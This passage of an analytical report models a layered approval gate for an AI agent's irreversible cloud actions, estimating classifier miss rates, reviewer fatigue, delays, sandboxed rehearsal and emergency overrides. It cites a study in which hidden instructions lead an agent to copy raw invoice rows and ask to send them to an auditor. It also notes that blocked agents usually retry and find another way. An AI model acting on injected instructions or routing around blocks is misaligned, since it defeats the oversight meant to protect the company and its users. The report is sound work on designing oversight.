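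| Second assessor | Dangerous commands missed | Wrong approvals a year without steps 1 and 2 | With steps 1 and 2 | With a delay as well |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 96 | 36 | 22 |
| A human approves every prompt | 86.4% | 83 | 31 | 19 |
| Action classifier | 11.0% | 10.6 | 4.0 | 2.4 |
| Both | 10.4% | 10.0 | 3.8 | 2.3 |

The human figure is probably generous. Three full-time reviewers would each face about 1,600 prompts a day, and the testers' catch rate had already dropped sharply after 50. Many users also stop reading prompts altogether. Anthropic found that 25% of interactive sessions start with permission checks switched off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that inadequate user review contributed to 105. In 80 of those, the user had let the agent proceed without asking, and in 31 the prompt didn't show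 what the command would do.

Adding human review to the classifier would prevent about one more wrong approval every five years, but it would take about 5,400 hours of reading a year. Reading only the 400 irreversible actions would take about 22 hours a year, so the company should use the classifier and have people read only those 400.

Turan (2026) reaches a similar conclusion in *Oversight Has a Capacity* by simulating a reviewer who is reliable for 25 requests and then tires. When the gate sent the reviewer every action, 57% of the dangerous ones got through, compared with 42% when it sent only 64% of actions. Turan assumes that people tire this way, so the simulation illustrates the argument but doesn't confirm it.

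The company also has to decide who can release an action that the classifier blocks. The classifier stops 32 of the 36 wrong actions a year. Suppose a person reviewed all 32 and wrongly released 24% of them, which is the rate for the best approval screen in a study described below. About eight more wrong actions would go ahead, tripling the total from four to about 12. Overruling a block on an irreversible action should therefore require a second engineer and a written reason. The calculation here assumes that nobody releases any of the 32.

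### After the classifier approves

**Step 4: a one-day delay.** Suppose 80% of the 400 actions can wait a day, and the owners of the affected systems stop half of the errors among them. The delay therefore stops 40% of all remaining errors. With eight owners, each gets about two notices per working day, which is few enough to read.

An estimate of half may be optimistic, because the errors that reach the owners are the ones the classifier missed, and the testers caught only 5% of those. An owner knows what depends on her system, which the testers didn't, but if she does no better than they did, the delay will stop almost none of these errors.

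**Step 5: A panel reviews the rarest cases.** In this example, it reviews two a month, chosen for the size of the possible loss. This barely changes the number of errors, but it may prevent the one that would cause the largest loss.

**Step 6 is confirmation at the moment of action.** Software checks again that nothing has changed since the approval. We assume that 60 of the 400 actions also need a person's decision, and that the final check stops a tenth of the remaining errors.

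What that person sees makes a large difference. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, asked 80 volunteers to each judge 12 requests, half of them unsafe. In one scenario, a user allows an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. Hidden instructions lead the agent to copy raw invoice rows into a file, and it then asks to send that file to the auditor. The recipient and the file name look fine.

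| What the volunteers saw | Unsafe requests approved | Good requests refused | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 8.3% | 16 seconds |
| The exact action, the user's original instruction and a full log | 32.5% | 12.5% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, with the combined effect stated | 24.2% | 14.2% | 33 seconds |

The gap between the last two rows could be due to chance, but the extra information seems worth the time. Real approvers will probably do worse than these volunteers, because they rarely see an unsafe request.

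**Step 7: review a sample.** Reviewers examine 50 irreversible actions a month, chosen at random, for ten minutes each.

The whole gate looks like this:

| Step | Basis for the figures | Wrong actions left a year | Staff hours a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| No gate | Assumption: 1% of 9,600 irreversible actions are wrong | 96 | 0 |
| 1. Make actions reversible | Assumption: works for half | 48 | 0, after setup |
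| 2. Test the request | Assumption: stops a quarter of errors | 36 | 1 |
| 3. Action classifier | Measured on blatant commands: misses 11.0% | 4.0 | 1 |
| 4. Delay | Assumption: stops 40% of errors | 2.4 | 3 |
| 5. Panel | Assumption: two cases, nine hours each | 2.4 | 18 |
| 6. Final check | Assumption: stops a tenth of errors | 2.1 | 1 |
| 7. Review | Assumption: 50 actions | 2.1 | 8 |

The sample can't confirm that only two errors a year get through. If two did, there would be a 23% chance that the year's 600 reviewed actions included at least one of them. Even if the reviewers found nothing wrong, the true number could plausibly be as high as 22.

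### What the gate costs

The gate takes about 32 staff hours a month, and the panel uses more than half of them. A person reading every prompt, at 16 seconds each, would need about 450 hours a month.

False alarms are more common than errors. If the classifier blocks 0.4% of harmless calls, as it did in Anthropic's own traffic, it will block about 400 a month. It should still check all 100,000 calls, because the labels that mark some as irreversible are unreliable. Most blocks only make the agent retry, since it usually finds another way. The hours above are based on one in ten blocks reaching a person, who spends two minutes on it. If the people confirming actions in step 6 behaved like Hossain and colleagues' volunteers, they would also refuse eight or nine good actions a month.

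The delay holds up 320 actions a month, nearly all of them fine. The company delays about 2,400 actions for each error an owner stops. If delaying an action by a day costs $5 on average, the delay is worthwhile when a typical error costs more than about $12,000, not counting the owners' time. If errors typically cost less than that, the company should skip the delay, unless someone outside the company would bear the loss.

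### Halving and doubling the assumptions

The table changes one assumption at a time and shows how many wrong actions a year get through, compared with 2.1 above.

| Assumption | Halved | Doubled |
|---|---|---|
| Share of calls that are irreversible (0.8%) | 1.1 | 4.3 |
| Share of those that are wrong (1%) | 1.1 | 4.3 |
| Classifier's miss rate (11.0%) | 1.1 | 4.3 |
| Share made reversible (50%) | 3.2 | 0 |
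| Errors stopped by testing the request (25%) | 2.5 | 1.4 |
| Errors stopped during the delay (40%) | 2.9 | 0.7 |
| Errors stopped by the final check (10%) | 2.3 | 1.9 |

A company won't make every action reversible, but each one it does make reversible leaves one fewer for the later steps to judge. Doubling all of the first three assumed values would let 17 wrong actions a year through, and halving them would let through about one every four years. The calculation is therefore more useful for comparing designs than for predicting losses.

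It also multiplies the steps together as if their errors were independent, so the true total is probably higher.

### Subtle mistakes

The 11.0% miss rate comes from clearly dangerous commands. An agent that maintains cloud systems is more likely to do something reasonable to the wrong target.

*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested Anthropic's auto mode on maintenance requests in which the user's aim was clear but the target or the risk wasn't. Auto mode missed 81.0% of the actions it should have stopped. One reason is that 36.8% of state-changing actions were file edits inside the project, which auto mode allows without running its classifier. But the classifier also missed 70.3% of the bad actions it did check and blocked 31.9% of the good ones.

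With an 81.0% miss rate, the company's gate would let through 16 wrong actions a year instead of two. That estimate is pessimistic because Ji and colleagues made every request ambiguous and Anthropic has since strengthened the classifier. At the classifier's 17% miss rate on real cases, the gate would let through about three wrong actions a year.

Sometimes the command doesn't contain the information an assessor needs. A routine clean-up command may delete temporary files in one project and the source code in another, depending on a script it runs. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes software that saves a copy of the workspace, runs each command with the network disconnected, and records which files changed and which passwords the command read. An AI model compares those effects with the user's request, and the software then either keeps the result or restores the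 copy.

Rehearsal was tested on 102 tasks with harm hidden inside a tool, and on safe versions with identical commands. With rehearsal, harm occurred in 7.8% of the dangerous tasks, compared with 62.7% under auto mode, which was run with a different company's model as its classifier. Rehearsal blocked 1.0% of the safe versions. The same approver blocked 61.8% of them when it judged without seeing the effects.

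Each decision took about three seconds, so the company should rehearse whatever it can. But restoring the copy can't recall an email or undo a change on another company's servers. Rehearsal helps least with actions like these, and they make up many of the 400 left after step 1.

### An emergency at two in the morning

A security alarm reports that the private key for the company's website certificate has appeared on a public site. The certificate proves to browsers that the website is genuine, and anyone with the key can now impersonate it. The agent can install a new certificate, which is reversible, but it also has to ask the issuer to revoke the old one. Revocation is permanent, and any system still using the old certificate may stop working.

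This action would normally wait a day. The emergency route removes the delay and the panel but keeps the request test, the classifier and the final check. It also has its own conditions:

- The alarm must come from the security system, and the software must confirm that the published key matches the certificate.
- Two on-call engineers must approve. Google similarly requires a justification and another person's approval for access to its live services. If one engineer doesn't answer within five minutes, the request goes to a deputy.
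- The approval covers this certificate only and expires after 30 minutes.
- Someone who didn't approve the action reviews it the next working day.

The company allows three uses of the emergency route a month, or about 1% of the actions that would otherwise wait. A fourth emergency could happen, so the route stays open, but the head of security has to approve each further use and explain what is causing the emergencies.

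Without a limit, people can start using the exception routinely. *A Study of Access Control Requirements for Healthcare Systems* (Rostad and Edsberg, 2006) examined a hospital where staff could override the usual limits on opening patient records. It found the overrides "too frequent and widespread to be considered exceptions". The log was too large to audit, and many recorded reasons were uninformative. The engineers should therefore write a reason in their own words instead of choosing "urgent" from a menu.

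### Signs that a gate has become a formality

| Sign | Assisted-dying counterpart | Innocent explanation | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost everything passes | Victoria refused none of 1,716 permits in three years, and Dutch committees faulted 7 of 10,341 cases in 2025 | Earlier checks removed the bad cases | Plant known bad requests |
| Exemptions keep rising | Oregon's rose from 20% to 30% in five years | More people ask late | Check what would have happened during the wait |
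| One approver handles most cases | One Oregon doctor wrote 101 of 637 prescriptions | Few others are willing or qualified | Have someone else decide a random sample again, without seeing the first answer |
| No referrals | Oregon recorded two psychiatric referrals in 2025 and sent no doctor to the medical board | Difficult cases drop out earlier | Plant a request that should go to the panel |
| Reports are missing | Oregon didn't know whether 179 of 637 patients had taken the drug | The paperwork is late | Compare the gate's log with the cloud provider's |

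Planted requests should target a dummy system, so that approving one does no harm. Some should be subtle, since catching a command to erase everything proves little about an approver. Approvers should know that tests happen but not when. Ten planted requests are enough to reveal a serious problem, because an approver who catches half of all bad requests has only about a 1 in 1,000 chance of approving all ten. A health regulator can't send a doctor a fake dying patient, but it could add an invented, flawed file to a review committee's caseload.

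Without such tests, a rising approval rate is hard to interpret. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code written by AI agents. The reviewers approved 27.9% of submissions in the earliest tenth of their reviews and 42.4% in the latest, while their comments per review fell by 22%. They may have become careless, or the agents may have written better code. Yu and colleagues think carelessness is more likely, but they had no measure of the code's quality. They suggest rotating reviewers and checking long runs of approvals. Rotation would also help when one approver handles most cases, though the company would lose some of her expertise.

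People may also approve more because they supervise differently. Anthropic found that experienced users of its coding agent let it run without approval in over 40% of sessions, compared with about 20% for new users, but interrupted it more often, in 9% of turns compared with 5%. That may be the better way to supervise reversible work, but interrupting an agent can't undo an irreversible action it has already taken.

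A falling exemption rate can also mislead. Oregon Right to Life, which opposes the state's law, objected to a bill that would have cut the 15-day wait to 48 hours. Far fewer patients would have needed an exemption under that bill, so the rate would probably have fallen even though patients had less time to reconsider. A company that shortens its delay can expect its exemption rate to fall for the same reason, which wouldn't mean its staff had become more careful.
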